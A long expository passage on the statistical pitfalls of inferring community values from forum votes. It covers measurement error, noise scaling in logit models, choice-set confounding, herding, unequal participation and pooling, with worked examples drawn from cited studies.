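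Li and colleagues had a reason to avoid human labels, since annotators often disagree. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people independently chose the main Schwartz value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts and agreed only 62.4 percent of the time. *Whose Values?* describes a post that everyone thought expressed concern for all people, though they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. The paper therefore models each reader's perception separately. If such disagreements follow community lines, generating the labels with one model applies a single reading to everybody without removing the disagreements.

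Sarcasm shows why it matters whose reading a score reflects. Suppose a member of the comedy community once lost his savings on a boat, and members have since answered any report of a financial disaster with "congratulations on the boat." A scorer trained on Llama's rewrites would probably rate this as polite and supportive, but members read it as a joke. *iSarcasm* (2019) cites a study that found differences between larger groups, in which Indian and American annotators disagreed about sarcasm more across nationalities than within them. The paper itself aims for labels that reflect the writer's intent, because outsiders may miss it. *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* (2020) also separates disagreement among readers from a failure to recognize the writer's intent. To explain votes, a score should reflect how members read the comment when they voted, which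 may match neither the writer's intent nor Llama's rewrite.

"Tradition" is ambiguous even without inside jokes. Borenstein and colleagues told their annotators that "I never went to church" expresses tradition even though it contradicts it, and they scored attitudes separately. PrefPalette's published scale for supportiveness runs from hostile through neutral to effusive. If its tradition scale works the same way, the church sentence would get a low score. The two methods could then give opposite tradition scores to a forum of former believers.

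Some evidence supports automatic scoring. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared their value scorer with human ratings of 4,503 Twitter/X posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's typical error against the average rating was 1.45 points, while an individual annotator's error against the other annotators was 1.74, so the model can predict the general view better than one person does. But the average pooled all the annotators, so a scorer can do well against it while overrating a value in one community and underrating it in another.

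### How scoring error shrinks a weight

Even errors that are purely random can create a false difference between groups. Write the score as $x^* = x + e$, where $x$ is the comment's true level of humor and $e$ is random error, unrelated to the true level and to the votes. The score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from true differences:

$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

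Suppose approval rises by $w$ for each point of true humor. A simple linear regression of approval on the score then gives, in a large sample,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x^*,y)}{\operatorname{Var}(x^*)} = \frac{w\operatorname{Var}(x)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\operatorname{Var}(e)} = Rw,$$

where $y$ is approval. This shrinkage is called *attenuation*. If the true weight is 1.0 in both forums but the reliability is 0.9 in one and 0.6 in the other, the fitted weights are 0.9 and 0.6. The first forum seems to care 50 percent more about humor, although the two care equally.

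The result is exact for a simple linear regression and approximate for a logit model. If the true differences in humor between paired comments are normally distributed with variance 1, and the error is also normal but can have a different variance, a standard approximation gives logit weights of about 0.88 and 0.56.

Reliability can differ between forums even when the scorer's errors are equally large in both. Suppose the error variance is 0.25 in each forum. The true variance of humor is 2.25 in the comedy community, where jokes range from terrible to brilliant, and 0.375 in the advice community, where most comments are about equally serious. The reliabilities are then $2.25/2.5 = 0.9$ and $0.375/0.625 = 0.6$.

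Scoring error can also change the ranking of attributes within one forum, which haphazard voting alone does not do. For example, humor and supportiveness might be unrelated, with true weights of 1.0 and 0.8. If humor is scored with a reliability of 0.6 and supportiveness with a reliability of 0.9, the fitted weights are about 0.60 and 0.72, so supportiveness appears to matter more than humor.

When attributes are correlated, some of the weight that one loses to measurement error shifts to the others. Suppose members of two forums care only about humor, with a true weight of 1.0, but funny comments also tend to be supportive, with a correlation of 0.5 and both true attributes in standard units. Supportiveness is scored perfectly in both forums, but the humor scores have a reliability of 0.6 in the first and 0.9 in the second. A linear regression then gives humor a weight of 0.53 and supportiveness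 a weight of 0.24 in the first forum, compared with 0.87 and 0.06 in the second. The first forum would wrongly appear to value supportiveness about four times as much as the second.

An analyst who knew the reliabilities could undo the simple shrinkage by dividing each weight by its reliability. To find out how much of the score reflects humor as members see it, she needs ratings from members of each forum. Running the scorer twice only tests its consistency, and a model can give the same comment the same score every time while missing every joke about the boat.

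## Can a difference in values be told from a difference in noise?

Even perfect attribute scores would not show how much a group cares about humor, because haphazard voting shrinks all of a group's fitted weights. As the comparison of the comedy and advice communities showed, a group that votes more consistently therefore appears to care more about everything.

To see why, suppose a member's approval of comment $i$ is

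$$U_i = \sum_k w_k x_{ik} + \tau\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $w_k$ is how much she cares about attribute $k$, $x_{ik}$ is the comment's level of that attribute, $\varepsilon_i$ is a random term of standard size, and $\tau$ is the amount of choice noise. She prefers comment 1 when $U_1 > U_2$. If the random terms follow a Gumbel distribution, the usual assumption, then the difference between two of them follows the logistic distribution. This gives the logit model again, with fitted weights

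$$\beta_k = \frac{w_k}{\tau}.$$

If every $w_k$ and $\tau$ doubled, the member's approval of every comment would double but she would make the same choices, so more votes can't separate the weights from the noise. The standard form of the model, set out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), gives the random terms a fixed unit scale. Within one group this only sets the unit in which we measure approval, but each group gets its own unit. In *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, Kuha and Mills (2017) liken comparing groups' estimates directly to measuring one group in inches and another in centimeters and treating the numbers as the same.

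Take three invented groups:

| | Fitted weights (humor, supportiveness) | Weights that sum to one | Noise that this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | (1, 0.5) | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.67 |
| Group B | (2, 1) | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.33 |
| Group C | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Group B's fitted weights are twice group A's. Its members may care twice as much about both attributes, care equally and vote with half the noise, or care half as much and vote with a quarter of the noise. No change in noise can turn group A's weights of (1, 0.5) into group C's (1, 1), so if the model is right, these two groups trade humor against supportiveness at different rates.

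### What counts as noise

In this model, noise includes every influence on a vote that the analyst didn't score, not just carelessness. If members of group A also care about accuracy, originality and good spelling, while members of group B care only about humor and supportiveness, group A's votes will look noisier and its fitted weights will be smaller. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) gives the size of this effect for the probit model, a close relative of the logit. Unmeasured influences whose variance is $\sigma^2$ times that of the noise already present divide every weight by $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. If $\sigma^2$ is 3, this halves every weight, which accounts for the whole difference between groups A and B.

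This happens even when the missing attributes are unrelated to humor and supportiveness. Leaving out an unrelated attribute shrinks the other weights in a logit model, though it does not bias them in a linear regression. Scoring more attributes therefore makes comparisons between groups safer, if the scores are good.

Disagreement among members also looks like noise. If 73 percent of a forum's members always choose the funnier comment and 27 percent always choose the less funny one, the fitted humor weight is 1.0, the same as group A's, although nobody votes at random. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives a real example from a snack experiment in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61 percent. If everyone had the same tastes and each snack had one fixed strength, the last figure would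 be above 84 percent. Choices between chocolate and fruit may be noisier because the two are hard to compare, or some people may always prefer fruit. Si found that differing tastes alone explained the pattern well, both here and in an experiment on judging images. Vote totals can't distinguish a divided community from an indecisive one, but repeated votes by the same members could.

Market researchers disagree about how much of the variation between consumers comes from differences in noise. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes the argument that much of it does, because some people's attribute weights are all larger or all smaller than other people's. It develops a model that allows for differences in both noise and tastes, but such a model still has to assume how each varies from person to person.

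### Ratios and shares

Dividing one fitted weight by another removes the noise:

$$\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2} = \frac{w_1/\tau}{w_2/\tau} = \frac{w_1}{w_2}.$$

One point of humor is worth two points of supportiveness in groups A and B and one point in group C. Economists often divide by the weight on price, which expresses the other weights in dollars. Votes have no price, so the analyst has to choose some other attribute as the unit, and a poor choice makes the ratios unstable. If the humor weight is 1.0 and the supportiveness weight is 0.05, the ratio is 20. Raising the supportiveness weight to 0.10, a change that might be well within its margin of error, cuts the ratio to 10.

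Ratios also fail when noise differs by attribute. Suppose members can tell at a glance which of two comments is funnier, but have to read carefully to judge which is more supportive, and often don't bother. Let $\tau_h$ be the noise when two comments differ only in humor, and $\tau_s$ the noise when they differ only in supportiveness. From such pairs, the analyst gets

$$\frac{\beta_h}{\beta_s} = \frac{w_h}{w_s}\cdot\frac{\tau_s}{\tau_h}.$$

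If members care equally about both attributes and $\tau_s$ is twice $\tau_h$, the ratio of the fitted humor weight to the fitted support weight is 2. For example, with $w_h = w_s = 1$ and $\tau_h = 1$, the fitted weights are (1, 0.5), the same as group A's. Members appear to prefer humor only because support takes more effort to judge.

With votes on single comments, noise that depends on an attribute can even reverse a weight's sign. Kuha and Mills work out what happens when an attribute $X$, which is either 0 or 1, raises the hidden response by $\beta$ and also multiplies the noise by $1+\delta$. If $\alpha$ is the average response when $X$ is 0, the fitted coefficient is

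$$\beta^* = \frac{\beta - \delta\alpha}{1+\delta}.$$

On a hypothetical forum where $\alpha = 2$, members upvote 88 percent of the serious comments they read. Jokes raise their approval by 0.5 on average, but tastes in jokes vary, so $\delta = 1$. The fitted coefficient is $(0.5 - 2)/2 = -0.75$, and members upvote only 78 percent of jokes. An analyst would wrongly conclude that members dislike humor. When most comments already get an upvote, extra noise mainly reduces upvotes. Comparing two otherwise equal comments avoids this reversal, because $\alpha$ is then zero and the noise can change only the size of the weight.

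Making the weights sum to one is another way to remove the noise. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Missing Coefficients*, which presents a method for adapting a language model to a person's pairwise choices. They write the log-odds of a choice as the weighted difference in scores divided by a noise parameter. They also require the weights to be positive and sum to one, so the weights and the noise each have a single solution. Proportions are enough for their purpose, which is to decide how much of each specialized model to mix together.

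Proportions can't show that one group cares more than another. Psychologists call test scores *ipsative* when each person's scores must add up to the same total, as when a test asks people to rank ten values. Someone who cares intensely about all ten and someone who hardly cares about any can give the same ranking. Likewise, two groups can have the same proportions even if one cares twice as much about every value.

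An attribute's share can also change when the group's concern for that attribute hasn't. Suppose group C is group A after its members have come to care twice as much about supportiveness, with their concern for humor and their noise unchanged. Humor's share falls from 0.67 to 0.5, and an analyst who tracked only that share would wrongly report that the group cared less about humor. PrefPalette's importance scores also sum to one, so they have this problem. The problem is less serious for Schwartz's theory, since he is mainly interested in how people rank their values.

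### Testing for equal weights

In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test of whether two groups have the same weights once their noise is allowed to differ. The analyst first fits the model to each group separately and adds the two log-likelihoods, $L_1 + L_2$. She then fits both groups together with one set of weights and a free noise ratio. To do this, she multiplies the second group's attribute scores by a constant, tries different constants, and keeps the one with the highest log-likelihood, $L_r$. The test statistic is

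$$2\big[(L_1 + L_2) - L_r\big].$$

With $K$ attributes, the separate models have $2K$ weights and the joint model has $K$ weights and one noise ratio. In large samples, the statistic therefore follows a chi-square distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom if the groups differ only in noise. If she doesn't reject equal weights, she can then test whether the noise is also equal.

The joint model can fit groups A and B perfectly with a ratio of 2, so there is nothing for the test to detect, however large the sample. Groups A and C do differ in a way the test can detect. Suppose members of each group judge pairs that differ by one point of humor and pairs that differ by one point of supportiveness. By a large-sample approximation, about 500 pairs of each kind per group would give an 80 percent chance of rejecting equal weights at the 5 percent level.

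Allison proposed essentially the same test for sociologists, who often fit separate logit models to two groups and compare the coefficients. His example is the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists from assistant to associate professor. Each additional published article raised the odds of promotion in a given year by about 8 percent for men and 4 percent for women. The difference was significant under the usual test, so departments appeared to give women less credit for their work.

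But every other coefficient was smaller for women too. Allison suggested that women's careers at the time were more varied, so unmeasured circumstances mattered more to their chances. When he let the noise differ by sex, the estimated noise was 26 percent lower for men. The statistic for equal coefficients was then 7.10 with 4 degrees of freedom ($p = 0.13$), so he couldn't reject the hypothesis that the same things mattered equally for both. He warned readers not to draw conclusions about discrimination from this reduced set of variables. Still, when nearly all of one group's coefficients are smaller than another's, as in his table, a difference in noise is a plausible explanation.

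Allison acknowledged that his test would almost never detect a difference if every true coefficient for women were 40 percent lower, which is the same problem as with groups A and B. He also offered a test for a single coefficient, such as the one for articles, but it requires the analyst to assume that at least one other coefficient is equal in both groups, and the analyst can't tell from the data which one.

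The answer can depend heavily on that choice. Here are three assumptions that fit the votes of our groups equally well:

| Assumption | Group B compared with A | Group C compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal noise | Cares twice as much about both | Cares equally about humor, twice as much about supportiveness |
| Equal concern for supportiveness | Cares equally about both | Cares half as much about humor |
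| Weights sum to one | Same shares | Smaller share for humor, larger for supportiveness |

Kuha and Mills object that Allison's remedy chooses a different constraint, which moves the assumption to another part of the model, and that the analyst can't use goodness of fit to determine which constraint is true. Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, argues that Allison's method can have serious problems and that researchers should not apply it routinely. He places it within a wider family, heterogeneous choice models, in which the analyst can model how noise varies. This helps only if she knows what makes votes noisier, such as long threads or new members.

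### When the vote itself is the target

Kuha and Mills also think that most researchers needn't worry about the problem. The coefficients correctly describe the yes-or-no outcome and are misleading only as estimates of a hidden continuous response, which here is approval. In 84 articles with such outcomes that cited this literature, Kuha and Mills found none that explicitly distinguished the outcome from a hidden response. Most were clearly about the outcome itself, such as death, marriage or owning a house.

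Kuha and Mills are right about those studies, and their argument also applies to some uses of attribute weights. A platform that wants to know how much an extra point of humor raises a comment's chance of winning can compare groups A and B directly. The chance is 0.73 in A and 0.88 in B, and both figures are correct whatever causes the difference. But an analyst who says that group B *values* humor more makes a claim about the hidden response. Kuha and Mills list economic choice models, where the hidden response is a difference in utility, among the cases where researchers may want to study the hidden response itself.

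For those cases they recommend measuring the hidden response with at least three indicators, such as votes, replies and shares. At least two must work the same way in both groups (the partial invariance described earlier). That is a demanding assumption, but it is easier to investigate than an assumption about noise in a single kind of vote.

The time people take to choose might also reveal how strongly they feel. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) train preference models on the assumption that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. In simulated data, their method matched the performance of a model trained on choices alone with 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons. But some people are faster than others, and some texts take longer to read, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare response times only within similar sets of choices, such as those of one annotator.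 This can show that a member prefers one joke more strongly than another, but not that comedy members care more than advice members, because it discards the comparison between people.

### Preferences and mistakes

So far we have assumed that members tend to vote for what they prefer and that their mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer from behavior without such assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes all her biases, habits and errors. Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behavior whatever the reward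 function is.

The formula $\beta_k = w_k/\tau$ shows a small version of this problem. Group A's fitted weights of (1, 0.5) are consistent with members who like humor and supportiveness, with $w = (1, 0.5)$ and $\tau = 1$. They are equally consistent with $w = (-1, -0.5)$ and $\tau = -1$, which describes members who dislike both and tend to vote for whichever comment they like less. We reject the second account because we assume that $\tau$ is positive, but the votes cannot test that assumption.

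Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't reliably identify her values. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so an explanation that gives her the opposite preferences is about as simple as the real one. Other bad explanations are among the simplest of all. One is that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment and never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they do not prove, that a realistic explanation is more complicated than these because it has to specify each human bias and its strength. They also note that their measure of simplicity depends on the language of the description, so the result holds only for languages they consider reasonable.

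More data wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Surveys have the same problem, because answering a question is also behavior. A survey answer is evidence about values only if we assume that people usually know what they value and report it honestly.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that close this gap *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as a sensible choice. If members tend to vote for what they prefer, with the same noise for every attribute, the signs and ratios of the weights are meaningful. If the noise is also equal in every group, comparisons of strength between groups are meaningful too. The first assumption seems reasonable for jokes, since it is implausible that comedy fans hate the jokes they upvote. It is less safe when mistakes are systematic. If members upvote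 whatever already has many votes, the habit will appear in the model as a taste for whatever early voters liked.

The theorem also explains why the problem of scale gets so little attention in research on learning preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann regard it as unproblematic that multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves behavior unchanged, since the preference order stays the same. That is true for one person or one group, but an analyst comparing two groups needs to know that number.

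### Priorities that leave no trace

Some priorities may not show up in pairwise choices at all, even if people answer sensibly. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) studies surveys that ask people how an automated rule should decide particular cases, such as which patient should get a kidney. Forum votes are not elicited this way, so the results do not automatically apply to them.

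In their simplest example, a rule allocates two equal goods, one at a time, to Anna or Ben (the names are ours). A respondent, who is related to Anna, gives equality a weight of 0.9 and favoring her family a weight of 0.1. A researcher asks her who should get the first good without saying who will get the second. Equality favors Anna if the second good will go to Ben, and Ben if it will go to Anna. If the respondent gives both possibilities equal consideration, these two arguments cancel and only her concern for family affects the answer. The same happens when the researcher asks about the second good.

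The researcher therefore learns a rule that gives both goods to Anna. On a scale where 1 would satisfy both priorities completely, that rule scores 0.10 by the respondent's own weights, while giving one good to each person scores 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that no method can recover the weight on equality from such comparisons, however many the respondent answers. Without that weight, the fitted model assumes ten times the respondent's actual concern for family, so her answers look ten times as noisy as they are. A group of committed egalitarians could look like careless people who slightly favor their relatives.

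Strong values can also look like noise when they conflict. A person torn between saving her mother and saving a thousand strangers may answer either way, and so may a person choosing between two things she doesn't care about. Their forced choices don't show which person is torn and which is indifferent. Flanigan and Si examined interviews with 20 people who had compared kidney patients and found that 18 showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard. In their simulations, letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn how they weigh different considerations. Flanigan and Si also propose asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret their comparisons.

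The nearest equivalent on a forum would be a member who wants a good mix of comments. She upvotes a serious reply when the thread is full of jokes, and a joke when everyone else is serious. Unlike the respondent choosing between Anna and Ben, she can see the other comments, so her preference affects her votes. An analyst could detect it by checking whether the humor weight changes with the number of jokes already in the thread. If the analyst fits a single humor weight to all the threads, the two kinds of vote may cancel out and make a member who cares a great deal about humor look indifferent to it.

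## What options did the group see, and which members responded?

The member who wants a good mix of comments votes according to what else is in the thread. Her votes also depend on which threads she sees. A person's *choice set* is the options they saw and could have responded to. Platforms fill feeds with posts that each member will probably like, and members open the threads that interest them, so two people in the same forum may have very different choice sets.

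Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, show how this can mislead an analyst. In their example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who pick a dog over a cat 25 percent of the time. The rest are dog people, who pick the dog 75 percent of the time. Nobody ever wants a fish. Three quarters of the cat people choose between a cat and a dog, and the others choose among a cat, a dog and a fish. For dog people it is the other way round. Half of those who see only a cat and a dog are therefore dog people, but 90 percent of those who also see a fish are. This gives

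$$P(\text{dog} \mid \text{cat, dog}) = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34 = 0.50,$$

$$P(\text{dog} \mid \text{cat, dog, fish}) = \tfrac1{10}\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac9{10}\cdot\tfrac34 = 0.70.$$

An analyst who didn't know about the two types would conclude that a fish makes a dog more appealing. If everyone had the same options, the figure would be 62.5 percent with or without the fish.

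Tomlinson and colleagues named this problem *choice set confounding*. It arises only when people's preferences differ and their options depend on who they are. When both conditions hold, people with fixed and sensible preferences can produce any pattern of choices, so the distortion has no limit.

In a forum, the problem could work like this. Half the members have a humor weight of 2 and the other half have a weight of 0. If everyone judged pairs in which one comment is a point funnier than the other, the funnier one would win 69 percent of the time, and the pooled weight would be 0.8. But the feed gives the humor lovers mostly very funny comments, so they rarely see a pair that differs in humor, and 80 percent of the judgments on such pairs come from the indifferent members. The funnier comment now wins only 58 percent of the time, and the pooled weight falls to 0.3. The forum looks less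 interested in humor because its recommender is good at finding jokes. (A recommender might also change what members like, which is a separate problem.)

### Evidence and corrections

Tomlinson and colleagues found signs of confounding in a survey of how San Francisco residents travel to work. Among 1,661 people with one particular set of options, 72 percent drove alone. Among 829 people who had the same options and could also cycle, 83 percent drove alone. Being able to cycle probably doesn't make driving more attractive. People's options in these data depended on their circumstances. For example, driving counted as an option only for people with a license and a car in the household. A model in which the available options change people's preferences fitted much better than one in which they don't ($p < 10^{-10}$). Once the models included the travelers' characteristics, the improvement was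 no longer significant ($p = 0.08$).

The researchers adapted two corrections from causal inference. One weights each choice by $1/P(C \mid x)$, where $C$ is the choice set and $x$ describes the person, so that choices from rarely shown sets count for more. In the forum example, humor lovers judge the relevant pairs a quarter as often as the other members, so counting each of their judgments four times brings the result back to 0.8. This works if $x$ includes everything about people that determined their options, and if everyone had some chance of seeing every set. The other correction puts $x$ into the choice model, so that preferences can vary with it. It requires $x$ to capture every relevant difference in taste, which is usually harder.

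Weighting sharply reduced the apparent importance of a low price in hotel bookings from Expedia. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that Expedia already shows people the kind of hotels they want, so people pick the cheapest of those, whereas location and star rating would matter more among random hotels. This is plausible, but the researchers had no bookings from random lists to test it.

An analyst of public Reddit data has only vote totals and so can't use either correction. A platform can use them, and it could also show some comments at random.

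### What a dataset can measure

The options may also lack variety. If the two comments in every pair are equally funny, researchers can't tell from the votes whether the group values humor. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues distinguish *measurable preferences*, the features that differ between the options in a dataset, from *expressed preferences*, the features that predict which option people choose.

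Analysts can estimate a feature's weight only very imprecisely when the feature hardly varies between options. When choices are close to even, the standard error of a logit weight is about $2/(s\sqrt n)$, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in the feature between the two options in a pair. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.06 if $s = 1$ but 0.63 if $s = 0.1$, so in the second case an analyst could easily mistake a humor weight of 0.5 for zero.

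Movva and colleagues find the features automatically, in three steps:

1. They turn the two texts in each pair into numerical summaries and subtract one from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network, then learns to rebuild the difference from 32 features, using about four for each pair.
2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match.
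3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects people's choices, controlling for length.

Only the last step uses the choices, so researchers could check what a dataset can measure before paying anyone to judge it. The regression also shows the sign of each effect, which PrefPalette's importance scores omit.

They applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture and a collection of Reddit comments. To compare preferences across five of them, they had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Several preferences conflicted:

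| Feature | Favored in | Disfavored in |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes and informality | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Refusing harmful requests | HH-RLHF | LMArena |
| A critical stance, stressing harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

The contrast between the Reddit and PRISM datasets doesn't establish that Reddit users value humor more than PRISM's participants do, because the participants, topics, options and instructions all differ. PRISM's organizers encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion with a chatbot, and someone who dislikes a flippant answer about abortion may enjoy jokes in other contexts. The contrast is probably real, whatever its cause, since *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) also found that PRISM's participants favored politer and less casual language than users of Chatbot Arena (the earlier name of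 LMArena).

In six of the seven datasets, people were asked for their judgments, usually about which of two chatbot answers was better. Only the Reddit dataset records engagement, in the form of votes. It doesn't represent any single community, because Movva and colleagues took at most 1,000 pairs of comments from each forum and pooled them. They also kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other.

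The options a group sees can produce a weight that looks like a value. In Community Alignment, an answer that emphasized environmental sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to win, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, so the annotators seem to have been rejecting off-topic answers.

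Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found little variety in the usual options. When they drew four answers to an everyday question from the same language model, the set included one expressing traditional values only 15 percent of the time, on average across 21 models. Asking a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60 percent. Standard training methods failed to learn a preference for traditional answers from the uniform sets but did much better with the diverse ones.

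Moderation can have the same effect. If the moderators of a bereavement forum delete every joke within minutes, the votes can't show whether members would have liked the jokes.

### Earlier votes and display order

Members may see the same comments with different scores. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested whether a comment's score affects how people vote on it, using a news site that works much like Reddit. Over five months, as MIT News reported, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments. When a comment's rating had been raised, the next person to see it was 32 percent more likely to rate it positively, and the comment's final rating was 25 percent higher on average. Comments with lowered ratings attracted more negative votes, but other users corrected them with positive votes, and the two effects canceled.

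Because the researchers chose the comments at random, the higher final ratings can't be due to quality. A raised rating might have attracted different voters instead of changing anyone's opinion, but Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the researchers found little evidence of this and that changed opinions were at least part of the effect. The herding appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, "fun" or general news. A comparison of a politics forum with a humor forum could therefore reflect a difference in herding.

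A difference in how much members copy each other's votes can outweigh a difference in taste. Suppose that in two forums, each member who votes independently has a 60 percent chance of choosing the funnier of two comments. In one forum, 101 members vote independently, and the funnier comment finishes ahead 98 percent of the time. In the other, everyone copies the first voter, so it finishes ahead 60 percent of the time. If an analyst fits a model to which comment finished ahead, as Li and colleagues did, a one-point difference in humor gets a weight of 3.9 in the first forum and 0.4 in the second, even though the members' tastes are identical. Real herding is much weaker than in this example.

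Display order matters as well, because people are more likely to read what is at the top. Lee, Jin and Mimno (2016), in *Beyond Exchangeability*, model both influences with what they call the *Chinese Voting Process*. A user first either writes a new response or picks an existing one, with a probability that falls with its display rank. She then votes on the one she picked:

$$P(\text{pick } j) \propto \left(\frac{1}{1+\text{rank}_j}\right)^{\tau}, \qquad P(\text{upvote}) = \sigma(q_j + \lambda r_j + \mu s_j + \nu u_j).$$

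Here $q_j$ is the response's underlying quality, $r_j$ and $s_j$ are the shares of positive and negative votes so far, and $u_j$ is its relative length. The parameter $\tau$ is the community's *trendiness*. If ranks start at 1, users pick the top response $5^\tau$ times as often as the one at rank 9, or about twice as often when $\tau$ is 0.5 and 25 times as often when $\tau$ is 2. The model's other summary of a community, *conformity*, is the typical odds that a vote agrees with the majority so far.

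Lee and colleagues fitted the model to Amazon reviews and 82 question-and-answer forums on StackExchange. The theoretical computer science forum had low trendiness and high conformity. The physics and mathematics forums, where many people want help with homework, were trendier. Amazon's users were the most drawn to top-ranked reviews and the most willing to disagree with the majority.

If early voters like jokes and the site sorts by votes, jokes rise to the top, and in a trendy community they collect most of the later votes. The fitted humor weight would be larger there than in a less trendy community with the same tastes. In PrefPalette, posting time improved predictions more than the 19 attributes did, as one would expect if exposure strongly influences votes.

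The conformity figure comes from the model's total odds of an upvote, which include the quality of the response, so a forum full of excellent answers would score high even if nobody looked at the earlier votes. The quality estimates have some outside support, since they tracked the tone of users' written comments more closely than display rank did. But Lee and colleagues needed the order in which votes arrived to estimate quality, and final totals don't show that order.

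### Who votes?

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) covers complete records from four news sites, with 140 million votes on 42 million comments. About half of the comments received no votes, and only 10 percent received ten or more. An analyst who needs a clear winner in each pair of comments will therefore study a small and unusual part of what members wrote.

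Commenters' names are visible, and records of their comments show very unequal participation. Pew Research Center (2016) counted almost 100,000 Reddit users who had named a presidential candidate in a comment, and six in ten had done so only once. In 2025, *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* reported on 520 Americans who discussed politics for four weeks in private Reddit communities. People who found the discussion toxic or disrespectful tended to stay silent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse*. The most active participants tended to be men and to be very interested in politics, according to the Max Planck Society's *Online discussions*. Voting takes less effort than commenting, so voters may be more typical of a forum than commenters are, but this can't be confirmed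 from public vote totals, which don't show who voted.

Unequal voting can reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose 5 percent of a forum's members cast 80 percent of the votes and have a humor weight of 1, while everyone else has a weight of −0.5. The chance that a comment one point funnier wins a randomly chosen vote is

$$0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.378 = 0.66,$$

which gives a pooled weight of 0.66. If every member voted equally often, the weight would be −0.43. The forum appears to like jokes although 95 percent of its members dislike them. An analyst with individual records could give each voter equal influence, but she would still know nothing about members who never vote.

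The number of voters affects the fitted weight even when voters are typical and vote independently. In the example where members choose the funnier comment 60 percent of the time, 101 voters produced a weight of 3.9. With 11 voters, the funnier comment finishes ahead only 75 percent of the time, and the weight is 1.1. Weights fitted to vote totals therefore tend to be larger in busier forums. Fitting the model to individual votes avoids this problem.

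### What pooling hides

Even when everyone votes equally often, opposite tastes cancel out. If humor has a weight of +2 for half the members and −2 for the other half, the pooled weight is 0, as if nobody cared about humor. Individual voting records would distinguish this divided forum from an indifferent one. If each member judges two pairs in which one comment is a point funnier, 79 percent of members in the divided forum choose the funnier comment both times or the less funny one both times, compared with 50 percent in the indifferent forum.

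Without individual records, an analyst could try to fit two types of voter at once. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that if two types each follow a Bradley-Terry model over at least five items, the exact pooled probabilities determine both types' preferences, except in rare special cases. The evenly divided forum is one of those cases, because every pair comes out at 50 percent whether the weights are ±2, ±1 or 0. The theorem could apply to a slightly uneven split, but it assumes exact probabilities, and an analyst would probably need an enormous number of votes to approximate them.

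Pooled votes may favor something other than what members like most on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study models that leave out something that affects people's choices, such as who is choosing. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks items by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an item beats another. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a separate score for every item. A model that builds scores from a few attributes can only approximate this ranking.

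In an invented forum, 60 percent of members belong to one camp and 40 percent to another. The numbers under each camp show how much its members like each of three comments.

| | Camp of 60% | Camp of 40% | Average liking | Average chance of beating another comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.60 |
| Factual answer | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Supportive reply | 1 | 10 | 4.6 | 0.40 |

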